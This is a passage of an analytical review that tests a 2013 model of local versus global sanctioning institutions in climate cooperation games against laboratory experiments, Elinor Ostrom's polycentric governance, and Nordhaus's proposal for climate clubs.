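Regions would also have to keep up their own efforts when others do more. Fines inside a region can't ensure this, because they apply to its members, not to the region as a whole. A region that never creates an institution, or that weakens its rules once others have secured the target, escapes every local fine. Other regions would need a way to penalise it or withhold a benefit from it, and somebody would have to pay for that too.

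## Do laboratory experiments bear the prediction out?

Nobody seems to have compared local with global sanctioning institutions in the laboratory, so experiments neither confirm nor refute the 2013 prediction. In the closest test, subgroups that could fine each other did no better at reaching a shared target than subgroups that could not. But those fines applied to whole subgroups, whereas the model's fines apply to individual defectors within their own group. In other experiments, players punished free-riding on a widely shared good even within small groups, but they rarely paid in advance for an institution that fined only defectors.

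### Nine players and a shared target

Milinski and Marotzke (2022), in *Economic experiments support Ostrom's polycentric approach to mitigating climate change*, tested the 2013 model alongside Elinor Ostrom's idea that many small efforts to cut emissions can add up to a global effect. They ran the experiment in 2014 and 2015 with 396 students from four German universities, in 44 groups of nine. Players had the same endowment as in the 2008 experiment and again chose to give 0, 2 or 4 euros in each of ten rounds. A group that gave less than 180 euros in total had a 90 per cent chance of losing its remaining money.

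Ten groups played without subgroups. The other 34 were each divided into three subgroups of three players. Even if a subgroup gave its fair share of 60 euros, it was safe only if the whole group reached 180 euros.

| Treatment | Groups | What subgroups could do | Estimated total given per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undivided | 10 | No subgroups | 173 euros |
| Rewarded subgroups | 12 | Earn a reward for approaching 60 euros | 186 euros |
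| Fining subgroups | 12 | Fine another subgroup | 176 euros |
| Plain subgroups | 10 | Neither | 178 euros |

The estimates in the last column come from how often the average player gave 0, 2 and 4 euros. The published frequencies add up to slightly less than ten rounds, so the totals could be up to about 4 euros too low.

Rewarded subgroups gave more than undivided groups (P = 0.045, meaning that chance alone would produce a gap this large less than 5 per cent of the time). Players in rewarded subgroups gave nothing in about two of the ten rounds, compared with three in undivided groups, and they gave the fair 2 euros more often. They gave 4 euros, more than the fair amount, about as often as players in undivided groups.

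The reward gave players a reason to contribute apart from the group target. Each member of a subgroup received 0.50 euros if the subgroup gave 52 euros. The reward rose in steps to 4 euros at 58 and 8 euros at 60, and players kept it even if the whole group missed its target. A player who gave the last 2 euros needed to reach 60 therefore received an extra 4 euros, whatever the other two subgroups did. Milinski and Marotzke described the reward to players as savings from an energy-efficient heat and power plant. It resembles the member-only benefits in the coalition models, whereas the 2013 model has no rewards.

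The rewards were also large compared with their effect. Players collected an average of 6.40 euros each, or about 58 euros per group, while rewarded groups contributed only about 13 euros more than undivided ones. This is reasonable if the money comes from lower energy bills, but it would be expensive for an institution that had to raise the money from its members.

It is unclear how much of the improvement came from dividing the group, because the successful treatment combined subgroups with rewards. The main text does not report a test comparing undivided groups with plain subgroups, which would isolate the effect of division. By the table's estimates, plain subgroups gave about 5 euros more than undivided groups, and rewards added about another 8 euros. With so few groups per treatment, the 5-euro gap could easily be chance. An undivided group with the same reward would help separate the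 two effects, but Milinski and Marotzke did not include one.

They also conclude that rewarded subgroups reached the target significantly more often than undivided groups, by about 30 per cent. But the P-value of 0.045 comes from a test of how much money groups gave, not how many reached the target. Close to a threshold, a small increase in contributions can turn many failures into successes, so both figures may be right, but the evidence is stronger for higher contributions than for more frequent success.

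### Why did the fines fail?

Subgroups that could impose fines gave no more than subgroups that could not (P = 0.55), even though they imposed about nine fines per group over the ten rounds. Two of a subgroup's three members had to vote for a fine, which cost each member of the fining subgroup 0.50 euros and each member of the fined subgroup 2 euros.

The fines mostly went to the subgroups that gave least, but had little effect on them. When one other subgroup fined a subgroup, its contributions rose slightly in the next round, but the increase could have been due to chance (P = 0.09). When both other subgroups fined it, its contributions rose to just above the fair share (P = 0.002). The improvement didn't last, and fines in the first half of the game had no detectable effect on how much players changed their contributions in the second half.

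Milinski and Marotzke blame how fair players reacted to being fined. A fined subgroup typically had one player who gave nothing and two who gave 2 euros, the fair share. In the rounds after a subgroup's first such fine, these two gave an average of 1.97 euros, compared with 2.37 euros for players in the same position in plain subgroups (P = 0.01). The fined players still gave almost exactly the fair share, but they had stopped giving the extra that similar players gave to make up for a free-rider.

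This explanation is plausible, but the evidence is weaker than the P-value suggests. The comparison treats 99 players as independent observations, although they came from at most 22 groups whose members reacted to one another.

The fines may also have been too small. A player who gave nothing instead of 2 euros saved exactly what one fine cost her. In the average fining group, players gave nothing about 18 times and subgroups imposed nine fines, so free-riding probably cost less than it saved. Giving nothing was clearly worse only when both other subgroups fined her, which cost her 4 euros. This would explain why only joint fines had a significant effect, even if nobody resented paying for a free-rider.

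Players in fining groups also received an extra 15 euros each to cover the fines, and they kept whatever was left even if the group missed its target. Players in plain subgroups had no money protected from the collective loss, so some of them may have contributed more, which would hide a small benefit of the fines.

The arrangement differed from the 2013 model in several ways.

| | Local institutions in the 2013 model | Fines in the experiment |
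|---|---|---|
| Who imposes a fine | Punishers in the defector's own group | Another subgroup, by majority vote |
| Who pays it | The defector | Every member of the fined subgroup |
| When enforcers pay | In advance, even if nobody defects | Only when they impose a fine |
| Size of one fine | Three times the contribution | The fair contribution for one round |
| Whom success protects | One small group | All nine players |

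Milinski and Marotzke acknowledge that groups in the model can protect themselves, but still present their result as contrary to its predictions. The result is better evidence against an extension of the model in which regions fine one another to protect a shared good. Those regions need some way to deal with a neighbour that does nothing, and the experiment suggests that modest fines on the neighbour's whole population won't work.

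The experiment also used only one level of risk, so it could not test whether the local advantage shrinks as risk rises. Its 90 per cent risk isn't directly comparable with a high risk in the model, because a fair share cost half of a player's money in the experiment but only a tenth in the model.

### Fining everyone for one player's choice

Fining a whole group is sometimes defended because its members are well placed to discipline each other. In Milinski and Marotzke's experiment, members of the fined subgroups couldn't punish one another. Chapkovski (2021), in *Strike one hundred to educate one*, let some players do so and compared collective fines with individual ones.

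The 108 participants played an ordinary public goods game in groups of three for 15 rounds. Each had 20 tokens per round, and every token contributed returned half a token to each member. A computer checked a group's contributions with a probability of one in three. If it found that a player had contributed 10 tokens or less, it took 7 tokens, either from that player alone or from all three members. In half of the treatments, players could then pay 1 token to take 2 from another member.

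| Average contribution, out of 20 tokens | Individual fines | Collective fines |
|---|---|---|
| Players cannot punish each other | 8.20 | 8.06 |
| Players can punish each other | 11.35 | 10.03 |

Collective fines made no detectable difference when players couldn't punish each other. When they could, contributions were lower under collective fines (P = 0.01), the opposite of what the argument for collective responsibility predicts. But this test appears to treat every decision as independent, and each player made 15. A regression that allows for repeated decisions estimates the overall effect at −0.7 tokens with a standard error of 1.2, so it can't rule out a small benefit or a larger harm.

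The average also combines opposite responses from men and women, which was unexpected. Where players could punish each other, men gave more under collective fines than under individual ones (14.7 tokens versus 10.0), while women gave less (8.1 versus 12.0). The averages imply that about 19 of the 27 players in the collective treatment were women, so a different mix of participants might have reversed the result. Chapkovski had not set out to study gender, and the samples are too small to support firm conclusions about it.

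Neither kind of fine was large enough to deter a player who cared only about money. The expected fine was about 2.3 tokens, while giving the 11 tokens needed to avoid it cost a net 5.5. Collective fines deter even less when a player expects someone else to fall short, because contributing won't protect her from the fine. In the 2013 model, by contrast, a contributor never pays a fine, whatever the rest of her group does.

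A clear majority of participants in Chapkovski's experiment considered collective fines unfair, which supports Milinski and Marotzke's account of why fair players cut back. Chapkovski also found that free-riders tended to comply in the round after their group paid a collective fine, but tended to give less after paying an individual fine. The compliance after collective fines is similar to the short-lived improvement after joint fines in Milinski and Marotzke's experiment.

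Collective fines may still be useful where nobody can reliably tell who contributed. *Cooperation through collective punishment and participation* studies groups whose members know the total exactly but receive unreliable information about individual contributions. An outside body that monitors a country's emissions often has the same problem, since it may know the national total but not who is responsible for it. A local institution is more likely to know who is responsible, and the 2013 model leaves out this possible advantage.

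### Does punishment help the wider good or only the subgroup?

In *The effect of punishment on cooperation in a multilevel public goods game*, Kitakaji and Inaba (2026) let players choose between contributing to their subgroup's good and to a wider one, and found that punishment mainly increased contributions to the wider good. This result does not support the concern that local punishers might push their neighbours to contribute to the subgroup at the expense of everyone else.

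The participants were 120 students at Kansai University in Japan, who played in groups of six, each divided into two subgroups of three. Every player received 40 points in each of 20 rounds. A point given to the subgroup's public good returned 0.67 points to each of its three members, or 2 points in total. A point given to the public good shared by the whole group returned 0.5 points to each of the six players, or 3 points in total. Each player therefore earned most by keeping their points, while the group earned most when players gave to the good shared by all six.

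In 10 of the 20 groups, players also received 20 points per round that they could spend on punishment or keep. Each point spent took 3 points from any one of the other five players. The table shows how players divided their 40 points.

| | Without punishment | With punishment |
|---|---|---|
| Kept | 52.6% | 25.2% |
| Given to the subgroup's good | 26.4% | 31.0% |
| Given to the wider good | 21.0% | 43.8% |

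With punishment available, players kept about 11 fewer points per round. They gave about 9 of these to the wider good and 2 to the subgroup's good, but the increase of 2 was not statistically significant. Kitakaji and Inaba report that both kinds of contribution rose in their main analysis, but that analysis measures each contribution relative to the points a player kept. If players kept less, the ratio for the subgroup's good would rise even if they gave it the same amount.

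Punishment within subgroups did not focus on local contributions either. Players spent similar amounts punishing each member of their own subgroup and each member of the other one. They punished members of their own subgroup for giving little to either good, and the statistical effect was somewhat larger for the wider good, even though they would have earned more from a contribution to the subgroup's good. They also punished members of the other subgroup for giving little to the wider good, but there was no clear evidence that they punished them for giving little to a local good that the punishers didn't share.

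These results are encouraging for local enforcement of a global good, but the evidence is only indirect. Players could punish anyone, so the experiment can't show what would have happened if they could punish only within their own subgroup. The average also hides a split between groups, with some moving towards the wider good and others towards the local ones. If real regions diverged in the same way, a wider good might depend on the regions that chose to support it.

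Punishment used up roughly half of the gain from extra cooperation. Based on the averages above, contributions produced about 20 more points per player per round with punishment than without, but players spent an average of 2.67 points on punishing others and lost about 8 points to being punished. Kitakaji and Inaba found no significant difference in net earnings between groups with and without punishment.

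An earlier experiment by Otten, Buskens and colleagues (2024), *Cooperation, punishment, and group change in multilevel public goods experiments*, gave a less favourable result. It also placed two local groups inside a larger one, and players could contribute locally, globally or not at all. The study's data record lists 220 participants in 55 groups. Punishment was less effective than in a game with a single public good, and it promoted cooperation only among players who had already solved a single-group problem. Otten and colleagues conclude that it helps to start small, which fits the 2013 suggestion of coordinating in small groups before attempting larger agreements.

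Kitakaji and Inaba think that the number of players and the repetition in their game made cooperation harder, and that players may therefore have relied more on punishment. The results may also be mixed because players disagree about what punishment is for. A player who loses points after contributing locally may think she should have contributed globally, or that someone resents her for contributing at all. The 2013 model avoids this difficulty because it has only one kind of contribution.

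A local good can itself reduce cooperation on a wider one. *Social identity and cooperation co-evolve in a multilevel public goods game* (Pilgrim, Stewart and Raihani, 2026) reports an online experiment with 171 groups of six and no punishment. Each player had one coin per round. If at least four players invested globally, all six received 2 coins each. In some groups, players could instead invest in a subgroup of three, whose members each received 2 coins if at least two of them invested there.

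Groups met the global threshold in 71.4 per cent of rounds without the local option, but in only 43.2 per cent with it. Players kept their coins about as often in both cases, so the local option mostly diverted contributions that would have gone to the global good. It also left players with slightly fewer coins on average (32.4 compared with 34.6), even though it gave them an extra way to earn. When Pilgrim and colleagues raised the global payoff from 2 to 2.5 coins, global investment mostly recovered.

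Milinski and Marotzke's subgroups could not divert money in this way, because everything they gave also counted towards the shared target. Dividing a population is therefore safer when local efforts also serve the global goal, as emissions cuts do, than when they compete with it for money, as spending on local flood defences might.

### Neighbours who withhold cooperation

Local enforcement sustained a group-wide public good in an experiment where enforcing cost nothing. In *Think global, act local*, Hauser, Hendriks and colleagues (2016) placed online participants in groups that averaged 39 people. In each of 20 rounds, players first chose how much of 20 units to give to a public good that doubled contributions and divided them among everyone in the group. Each player then decided, separately for each of two fixed neighbours, whether to pay 6 units to give that neighbour 18.

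In groups where players could see how much their neighbours had given to the public good, they gave about 5.7 units more than players who couldn't see this, and their contributions stayed stable while the others' declined. Players enforced contributions mostly by refusing to help neighbours who had given less than they had. A refusal from one neighbour had no effect, but low contributors gave about 2 units more after both neighbours refused them. Milinski and Marotzke's subgroups likewise responded clearly only when both other subgroups fined them.

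The effect also appeared in a game with 1,000 people, where each player had one partner and saw that partner's contribution. The difference was smaller, at about 1.5 units, but contributions again held steady only when players could link the two games.

A player who refuses to help saves 6 units, so nobody has to volunteer to pay for enforcement, at least in that round. This removes the second-order free-riding that weakens punishers in the 2013 model. Refusals also target individuals, which avoids the unfairness of fining a whole group. Hauser and colleagues therefore provide the best experimental evidence that local pressure can protect a widely shared good, but their players used existing relationships rather than institutions. The method works only if neighbours have something to withhold and can see each other's contributions.

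### Will people pay for an institution in advance?

The players in these experiments decided whom to punish after seeing what others had done, whereas punishers in the 2013 model pay in advance. Traulsen and colleagues found that few players paid the tax for a punishment pool (the "police") when, as in the model, it fined only defectors.

This counts against the model, but perhaps not decisively. Local institutions in the running example need only about six punishers in 100 players, so they can survive even if most people refuse to pay. In the experiment by Traulsen and colleagues, one taxpayer was also enough to make defection unprofitable. If all five players took part, a player who contributed 0.50 euros got 0.31 back, for a net cost of 0.19, while the police funded by a single taxpayer fined each defector 1 euro.

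The tax was also much higher relative to the contribution than in the 2013 model. In the experiment it equalled the contribution, whereas in the model it is less than a third of it. More people might volunteer if the tax were lower. But each group in the experiment had its own institution, so the experiment can't show whether people are more willing to fund a local institution than a global one.

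When the police also fined contributors who hadn't paid the tax, a majority of a group's members chose to pay in 83 per cent of the last ten rounds. Average earnings were about 0.51 euros per round, less than half the 1.05 euros that players would earn if everyone contributed and nobody paid for punishment. Compulsory funding may therefore make institutions last longer than the 2013 model allows, but group achievement would not reflect these low earnings.

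### The missing experiment

The missing experiment would keep the fine and the tax the same and vary only whether an institution covers one group or the whole population. Volunteers would fund the institution in advance, and it would fine individual defectors. Ozono and colleagues suggested in 2017 that researchers study how population structure affects pool punishment, and the question still seems open for collective-risk games.

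Sixteen players in four groups of four would be enough to test the main mechanism. Under the 2013 rule, a quarter of the players must fund an institution, so a local one needs one volunteer and a global one needs four. If players volunteer independently, the chance that an institution exists is as follows.

| Chance that each player volunteers | A given group has a local institution | The population has a global institution |
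|---|---|---|
| 10% | 34% | 7% |
| 25% | 68% | 60% |
| 50% | 94% | 99% |

Local institutions should therefore have a clear advantage when volunteers are rare and lose it when volunteers are common. The experiment could check whether real players volunteer at different rates for the two kinds of institution, though players in the model have no reason to.

Testing low risk would require a lower contribution target than the one in the 2008 design. At a risk of 20 per cent, players who all keep their 40 euros end up with 32 on average, while players who all give the fair share of 20 euros end up with only 20, so they do better by missing the target. If the fair share were 4 euros, a tenth of the endowment as in the model, meeting the target would leave each player with 36 euros, more than the average from giving nothing.

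The game would also have to last longer. In the running example, each player reconsiders her strategy about 33 times in the time a successful global institution takes to decline. A ten-round game would probably end while the institution still looked successful, and even the 25 rounds that Traulsen and colleagues used might be too few.

Finally, the experiment should have two versions, one in which each group has its own threshold and one in which all 16 players share a single threshold. The first would test the model as Vasconcelos and colleagues wrote it. The second would show whether local fines still help when no group can make itself safe. Milinski and Marotzke's experiment did not test this because players could not fine members of their own subgroup.

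## Is the result evidence for polycentric governance?

The 2013 result supports one part of the case for polycentric governance, namely that small groups can start enforcing rules without waiting for a central authority. It leaves most of the case untested, because the model's local institutions don't learn from one another, adjust to one another or belong to any larger system. Vasconcelos and colleagues nevertheless describe their result as support for a polycentric approach, citing the political scientist Elinor Ostrom, who applied the idea to climate change. There is good evidence for her argument in the case of forests and city services, but much less for greenhouse gas emissions.

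### Where the idea comes from

The term "polycentric" entered political science through a dispute about American cities. Critics in the 1950s thought metropolitan areas were chaotic because so many large and small governments operated in the same place. Vincent Ostrom, Charles Tiebout and Robert Warren replied in a 1961 article that many formally independent centres of decision making could function as a system, but only to the extent that they took each other into account, cooperated by contract or used central mechanisms to settle conflicts. In 1999 Vincent Ostrom defined a polycentric order as one whose parts act independently and adjust to one another "within a general system of rules".

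By that definition, having many institutions doesn't make a system polycentric. Twenty-five groups that each fine their own members but don't interact or share any rules are only decentralised.

Research on city services supported the 1961 argument. Elinor Ostrom and her colleagues compared police departments that served similar neighbourhoods within the same metropolitan area. They never found a large department that outperformed the smaller ones in direct services to citizens. But they also found that governing a metropolitan area well required large units too. A police patrol mostly benefits the neighbourhood it serves, so these findings concern a local good.

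Ostrom (2009) extended the argument to a global good in *A Polycentric Approach for Coping with Climate Change*, a background paper for the World Bank. She argued against the conventional theory of collective action, which predicts that nobody will cut emissions unless an outside authority makes them. Ostrom (2010) developed the case further in *Polycentric systems for coping with collective action and global environmental change*. She wrote that a treaty was a major step that leaders needed to take as soon as they could agree on one, but she objected to doing nothing in the meantime.

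Vasconcelos and colleagues conclude in favour of multiple institutions "instead of a single global one", whereas Ostrom wanted local and regional efforts as well as a global one.

### How is polycentric governance supposed to work?

Ostrom's argument starts with trust. People will make sacrifices for the common good if they believe that most others are doing the same, and they find this easier to believe when they can talk to the others, learn their reputations and see what they do. A purely global policy asks people to trust distant strangers. Those who fear that others are taking advantage of them may try to appear to cut emissions rather than actually cut them. In her Nobel lecture, *Beyond Markets and States* (2010), Ostrom said that scholars were still developing a general theory of choice that recognises the central role of trust.

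Monitoring helps sustain that trust. Ostrom reports a study she did with Clark Gibson and John Williams of 178 groups of forest users in 12 countries. Forests were in better condition where the local group regularly monitored its members and punished rule-breaking, whatever the group's social ties, dependence on the forest or formal organisation. This is a correlation, and groups with healthier forests may have more reason to guard them. But it is evidence about the condition of a resource, which is rare in this literature.

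Local action can also bring local benefits. Insulation lowers a household's energy bills, and cleaner transport improves a city's air. Some of these actions would pay for themselves, in which case the obstacle is the upfront cost rather than free-riding. Berkeley, California, addressed this by paying for solar panels and efficiency improvements and recovering the money through property taxes over 20 years. The program did not need fines to attract owners, who applied for the whole $1.5 million pilot budget within ten minutes.

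Polycentric governance also lets different places try different policies and compare the results. An electricity utility in Sacramento, for example, sent 35,000 randomly chosen customers a statement comparing their energy use with their neighbours'. Six months later, these customers had reduced their use by 2 per cent more than customers who received ordinary statements. Other utilities could then copy the idea.

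Ostrom still expects larger units in a polycentric system to deal with non-contributors, "local tyrants" and unfair discrimination, and to pay for major scientific research. They can also make it harder for wealthy people to avoid their share of the cost by moving to a tax haven.

Graduated sanctions, which are mild for a first or minor offence and harsher for repeated or serious ones, come from Ostrom's earlier work on long-lived local commons. Neither of her climate papers mentions them. Couto and colleagues use the term for a fine that depends on how many others defect, so a first offender in a group full of defectors pays the most, whereas the same offender would pay little under Ostrom's version.

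### The weaknesses Ostrom concedes

Ostrom calls polycentric systems "not a panacea" and discusses their problems. One is leakage, where a cut in one place causes emissions to rise elsewhere. A factory may move to a country with weaker rules, or a ban on logging in one forest may raise timber prices and encourage logging in another. Inconsistent policies are a related problem, because a firm may not develop a cleaner technology if it can sell it in only a few places.

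She also worries about poor certification and about firms that game the rules. Her main example of gaming is the Clean Development Mechanism, a scheme under the Kyoto Protocol that let industrialised countries buy credits for emission cuts in developing ones. Payments for destroying one industrial gas exceeded €4.7 billion, although the work would have cost about €100 million. A global treaty set up this scheme, so gaming is not confined to local policy.

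Ostrom's most serious concession is about free-riding. She acknowledges that many governments and firms were still increasing their emissions substantially without adopting any policy to reduce them. She replies that some would also try to free-ride under a treaty, which is true but doesn't solve the problem. She explains how groups discipline their own members in much more detail than how a group of countries could discipline a country that does nothing.

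### What does the model share with Ostrom's argument?

The 2013 model includes small groups and enforcement that users fund themselves, but little else from Ostrom's argument.

| Part of Ostrom's argument | In the 2013 model |
|---|---|
| Small groups | Yes, groups of four in the main example |
| Users pay for their own enforcement | Partly, because only volunteers pay |
| Monitoring | Perfect and free |
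| Trust and reputation | No, players meet at random and have no reputations |
| Local benefits alongside global ones | Only local benefits |
| Learning which policies work | No, players copy individuals who earn more |
| Nested levels | No, institutions are either all local or global |
| Mutual adjustment and overlap | No |
| Leakage between places | No |

The model's clearest contribution is to show how enforcement can begin. Ostrom says that groups can act before a global authority exists. In the model, a local institution can start with far fewer punishers than a global one, which adds a precise reason why acting first might matter. This advantage depends on the low local quorum.

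Small groups do better in both Ostrom's account and the model, but for different reasons. Ostrom attributes their success to members knowing and trusting one another, whereas the model's groups consist of strangers and benefit only from being small. This benefit would be the same without any trust, so it is not evidence for her account of trust.

The model and Ostrom's communities also differ in who pays for enforcement. The model relies on volunteers. In some of the lasting local institutions that Ostrom describes, every user takes a turn as monitor, and in others all the users contribute to hiring one. If the members of a group of four took turns paying the model's tax of 0.03, each would pay 0.0075 on average, and no contributor could earn more by leaving the tax to others. This would end the second-order free-riding that weakens the model's institutions, provided the group could make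 everyone take a turn, which Ostrom's communities have rules to do.

### Copying what works

In Vasconcelos and colleagues' model, players imitate one another across groups. This differs from Ostrom's learning from experiments because the players copy people rather than policies. Copying the higher earners gradually weakens the institutions. The players also have no better policy to discover, because every local institution levies the same tax and the same fine.

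Comparing groups instead of individuals wouldn't necessarily help. For example, at a risk of 0.2, local institutions sustain a cooperative state with 6 punishers, 80 cooperators and 14 defectors.

| | Groups with a punisher | Groups without one |
|---|---|---|
| Share that reach the threshold | 95% | 90% |
| Average earnings per member | 0.86 | 0.89 |

Groups with a punisher succeed slightly more often, but their members earn less on average because they pay the taxes and fines. Without these institutions, though, cooperation at this level of risk would collapse. Players judge defection by its average payoff across all groups, so a fine in one group discourages defection in every other group too. Comparing groups with and without a punisher misses this effect, and someone who relied on that comparison would probably conclude that the institutions weren't worth having.

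If enforcement in one city also changes behaviour in neighbouring cities, comparing the cities will understate the value of enforcement. Ostrom's case for policy experiments therefore works best for policies that affect only the place where they are adopted, such as the statements to customers in Sacramento.

### Could a higher level help local institutions?

Because the model only compares local institutions with a global one, it can't show whether combining them would work better than either alone. A change to the running example suggests that it might. Suppose a higher-level institution collected the same levy from every player and used it to refund the punishers' tax. Punishers and cooperators would then earn the same, and about half of the contributors would be punishers on average, although their number would fluctuate widely. The expected local fine would average roughly 0.2 instead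 of 0.05, and the levy would be about 0.015 per player.

The higher level in this example only keeps the local institutions funded and never fines defectors. But it must be able to collect the levy, which requires an authority that the 2013 model doesn't include and that the world as a whole largely lacks. Within a country, a national government could do this for its cities or regions.

Research on real commons also points towards combining levels of governance. Berkes (2002), in *Cross-Scale Institutional Linkages*, reviewed several decades of work and concluded that neither local nor higher-level management works well by itself. Many fish stocks travel beyond the waters of the community that manages them. The Caribbean flying fish ranges through the waters of at least six island nations, so no village or government can protect it alone.

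Higher levels of government can also do harm. Nepal nationalised its forests in 1957 to slow deforestation, but this weakened the local institutions that had shared out forest resources and in practice left the forests open to everyone. Governments have done better when they legally recognised local rules, which makes it easier for communities to enforce them. Berkes also discusses co-management, in which a government and local users share power. This takes time, since governments have little incentive to give up power and the two sides may need about a decade to build trust.

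These findings count against reading the 2013 result as a choice between local and global institutions. They don't show that the model is wrong about how enforcement begins. They also don't establish what would work for the climate, because Berkes's chapter covers only links between local institutions and national governments.

Leakage is another reason for some coordination above the local level. In the earlier example, the world target was 75 contributors and 19 enforcing regions supplied 76. If just 2 per cent of the effect of their contributions leaked to the other six regions, the world would miss its target. Every institution would have done its job, and none could make up the shortfall by fining its own members.

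### Who decides, and for whom?

Small institutions are not automatically legitimate. *Legitimacy and Accountability in Polycentric Climate Governance* (Zelli, Bäckstrand and Schleifer, 2018) distinguishes normative legitimacy, which depends on whether an institution meets democratic standards such as participation, transparency and accountability, from sociological legitimacy, which depends on whether people accept it. The chapter argues that research on polycentric climate governance has concentrated on effectiveness and paid too little attention to who takes part in decisions and who holds decision makers accountable.

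The 2013 model is an example of this neglect. A lone punisher can have the rest of her group fined without their consent, and they cannot appeal or vote her out. Such an institution would fail most democratic tests, and it might also fail in practice. Ostrom points out that enforcement costs much less when people approve of a policy and consider it fair. If people resented a one-person institution, it could cost much more than a tax of 0.03.

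Power can also be concentrated even when there are many centres of decision making. Kaiser (2022), in *Rethinking polycentricity*, examined 174 transnational climate arrangements, led by bodies such as cities, businesses and non-governmental organisations, and the 1,196 participants with decision-making power in them. Most of this activity clustered in the global North and its existing diplomatic centres. Kaiser calls this "concentrated polycentricity" and suggests that rules shared with the official international system may help explain it.

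In a chapter on equity in the same book as Zelli's, Chukwumerije Okereke similarly warns that actors with greater resources may have created or taken over some of the new centres for their own advantage. *North-South relations responsibilities and agendas in Earth System Governance* also describes how Northern control of forums and agendas repeatedly marginalises Southern perspectives. It links these imbalances to failures to solve the underlying ecological and social problems.

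The 2013 model can't represent any of this because its players are identical. It has no equivalent of a country that has contributed little to climate change but stands to lose a great deal from it, or of a country rich enough to fund an institution and choose its rules.

### The case its defenders make

Supporters of polycentric governance often begin with the shortcomings of global governance. *Advantages of a Polycentric Approach to Climate Change Policy* (Cole, 2015), for example, traces the interest in policies below the global level to the lack of progress in global negotiations. That lack of progress is a reasonable argument for acting locally while negotiations continue, but it doesn't show that local action will be enough.

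*The Continuing Case for a Polycentric Approach for Coping with Climate Change* makes a more ambitious claim, listing six advantages of polycentric governance: competition between decision makers, cooperation between them, a sense of legitimacy that encourages people to take part, learning through experiments, resilience, and good outcomes that nobody planned centrally. The 2013 model bears directly only on resilience. Its local institutions are more resilient in the limited sense that some keep operating when most groups have none.

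*The Continuing Case* also makes a different comparison from the one in the model. It compares polycentric systems with national governments that try to direct climate policy from the centre, whereas Vasconcelos and colleagues compare small groups with a single global institution. A national government would be the central authority in the first comparison but could be one of the local institutions in the second, so evidence for one comparison doesn't automatically apply to the other.

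Fisheries show how much the choice of comparison matters. Ostrom criticises national governments for subsidising fishing fleets after international law gave countries control of the waters within 200 nautical miles of their coasts. She presents this as a failure of large units, and a country is large compared with a fishing village. But the law had moved power down from the international level, so the case also shows that smaller units don't always manage a resource better.

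### Have researchers measured lower emissions?

Ostrom's own climate papers contain more evidence of activity than of results. By 2010, the mayors of 1,026 American cities had pledged to cut emissions to at least 5 per cent below 1990 levels, but these pledges don't establish that emissions fell. She reports that London's carbon dioxide levels fell by 20 per cent between 2003 and 2006, after the city began charging drivers to enter the centre. Her source is a Wikipedia article, which also credits better vehicle technology. Ostrom accepted that these efforts had not yet produced a major reduction in global emissions.

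Her strongest claim about emissions is that the European Union's trading scheme reduced them substantially. She cites a 2 per cent fall between 1990 and 2005, but trading only started in 2005, so the scheme can explain little of that fall.

The evidence is better for air pollution. A study that Ostrom cites found that 51 American metropolitan areas had cut fine-particle pollution by a third and that the cleaner air had added about a third of a year to average life expectancy. These measured outcomes show that local benefits can be large. But a federal agency helped the cities by running the monitoring network and setting national standards. Fine particles also do much of their harm close to their source, so a city has more reason to cut them than to cut carbon dioxide.

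Later research has mostly studied how polycentric climate governance works. *Polycentric Climate Governance* (Kellner, Petrovics and Huitema, 2024) reports that the project presented in *Governing Climate Change* (Jordan, Huitema and colleagues, 2018) found extensive experimentation with new approaches. The project also found that initiatives adjusted to one another by competing and trying to replace each other, as well as by cooperating and learning. These findings support Ostrom's description of the system, but more experiments don't necessarily mean lower emissions.

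Kellner and colleagues reviewed 28 empirical studies published since 2015, the year of the Paris climate agreement. They looked at the role of the state, the spread of local action, local democratic preferences and power. They found that national governments matter a great deal and that transnational networks help local initiatives share knowledge. The first finding fits Berkes's argument about linking levels and suggests that local climate action often depends on the state rather than replacing it.

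The review can't show whether polycentric governance reduces emissions. Kellner and colleagues mention performance as a possible topic but chose the other four. Their May 2023 search included only work that used the language of polycentric governance, so it may well have missed studies that measured outcomes under other names. None of the 28 studies examined the global scale, most of the national and local ones came from Europe, and the main sources were interviews, documents and observation. Such studies are good at explaining how a network operates but less suited to estimating how much it has reduced carbon dioxide emissions.

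The effect of polycentric governance is also hard to measure because it is unclear what to compare it with. Kellner and colleagues note that the global system before the Paris agreement was less centralised than people often assume, and that most states themselves contain many centres of power. Researchers have proposed a scale for measuring how polycentric a system is, but few later studies have used it, which makes it hard to test whether more polycentric systems cut emissions faster. Even if one city's emissions fell, researchers would need to check its neighbours' emissions in case the polluting activity had moved there.

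## What does the result suggest for climate agreements?

The 2013 result suggests that countries should begin with agreements that a few willing members can enforce. It gives much weaker support for penalising only those members, because emissions from outside the group harm them as much as their own do. The most promising designs start small but can also penalise outsiders. The Montreal Protocol, the most successful environmental treaty so far, was a single global agreement that could penalise outsiders.

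### What the model implies and what its authors recommend

Negotiators of a climate agreement have to decide how many countries take part, who pays for enforcement, whom the agreement can penalise and whether to merge it with other agreements later. The 2013 model's results on these questions apply to groups that each have their own target and their own loss. Most of these results change when the groups share one climate, as countries do.

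| Design question | In the 2013 model | With a shared climate |
|---|---|---|
| How large should a group be? | As small as possible | Large enough for its own effort to affect the outcome |
| Who should fund enforcement? | Volunteers, if one per group is enough | Every member, or members who gain from enforcing |
| Who should face penalties? | Members only | Outsiders too |
| When should groups merge? | Never | When enough members will support a common penalty |

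Vasconcelos and colleagues sensibly advise starting small and later seeking larger agreements, or agreements between groups, but this advice doesn't follow from their results, because merging has no benefit in the model. They also warn that growth makes coordination harder, and mention the Western Climate Initiative, a partnership of North American states and provinces, as a group that had grown.

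### Penalising countries that stay out

*Climate Clubs* (Nordhaus, 2015) proposed an agreement whose members charge a minimum price for carbon dioxide emissions and put a uniform tariff on all imports from non-member countries. A climate club therefore penalises countries for not joining, whereas a local institution in the 2013 model fines only its own members.

Nordhaus starts with the carbon price each country would set on its own. If each tonne of carbon dioxide does $25 of damage worldwide, a country with a tenth of the world economy suffers about $2.50 of it, so it has reason to charge only $2.50 per tonne. In a world of ten equal countries, the average carbon price would be a tenth of the efficient level. Using countries' actual sizes, Nordhaus estimates that it would be about 12 per cent of that level.

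Small agreements improve on this only slightly. Two countries that act together count each other's damage and double their price to $5. In Nordhaus's simplest case, the only stable agreements have two or three members, because in larger ones a country gains more by leaving and relying on the rest. Ten identical countries would form five pairs, and the world carbon price would reach only a fifth of the efficient level. This suggests that many small climate agreements would not add up to enough without penalties.

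A tariff on outsiders changes the calculation. The table gives Nordhaus's estimates for the United States, in billions of 2011 dollars a year, when the club's carbon price is $25 and all other high-income countries have joined.

| | US joins | US stays out | Gain from joining |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tariff | −1.2 | 7.0 | −8.2 |
| 4% tariff on outsiders | 35.5 | −8.6 | 44.1 |

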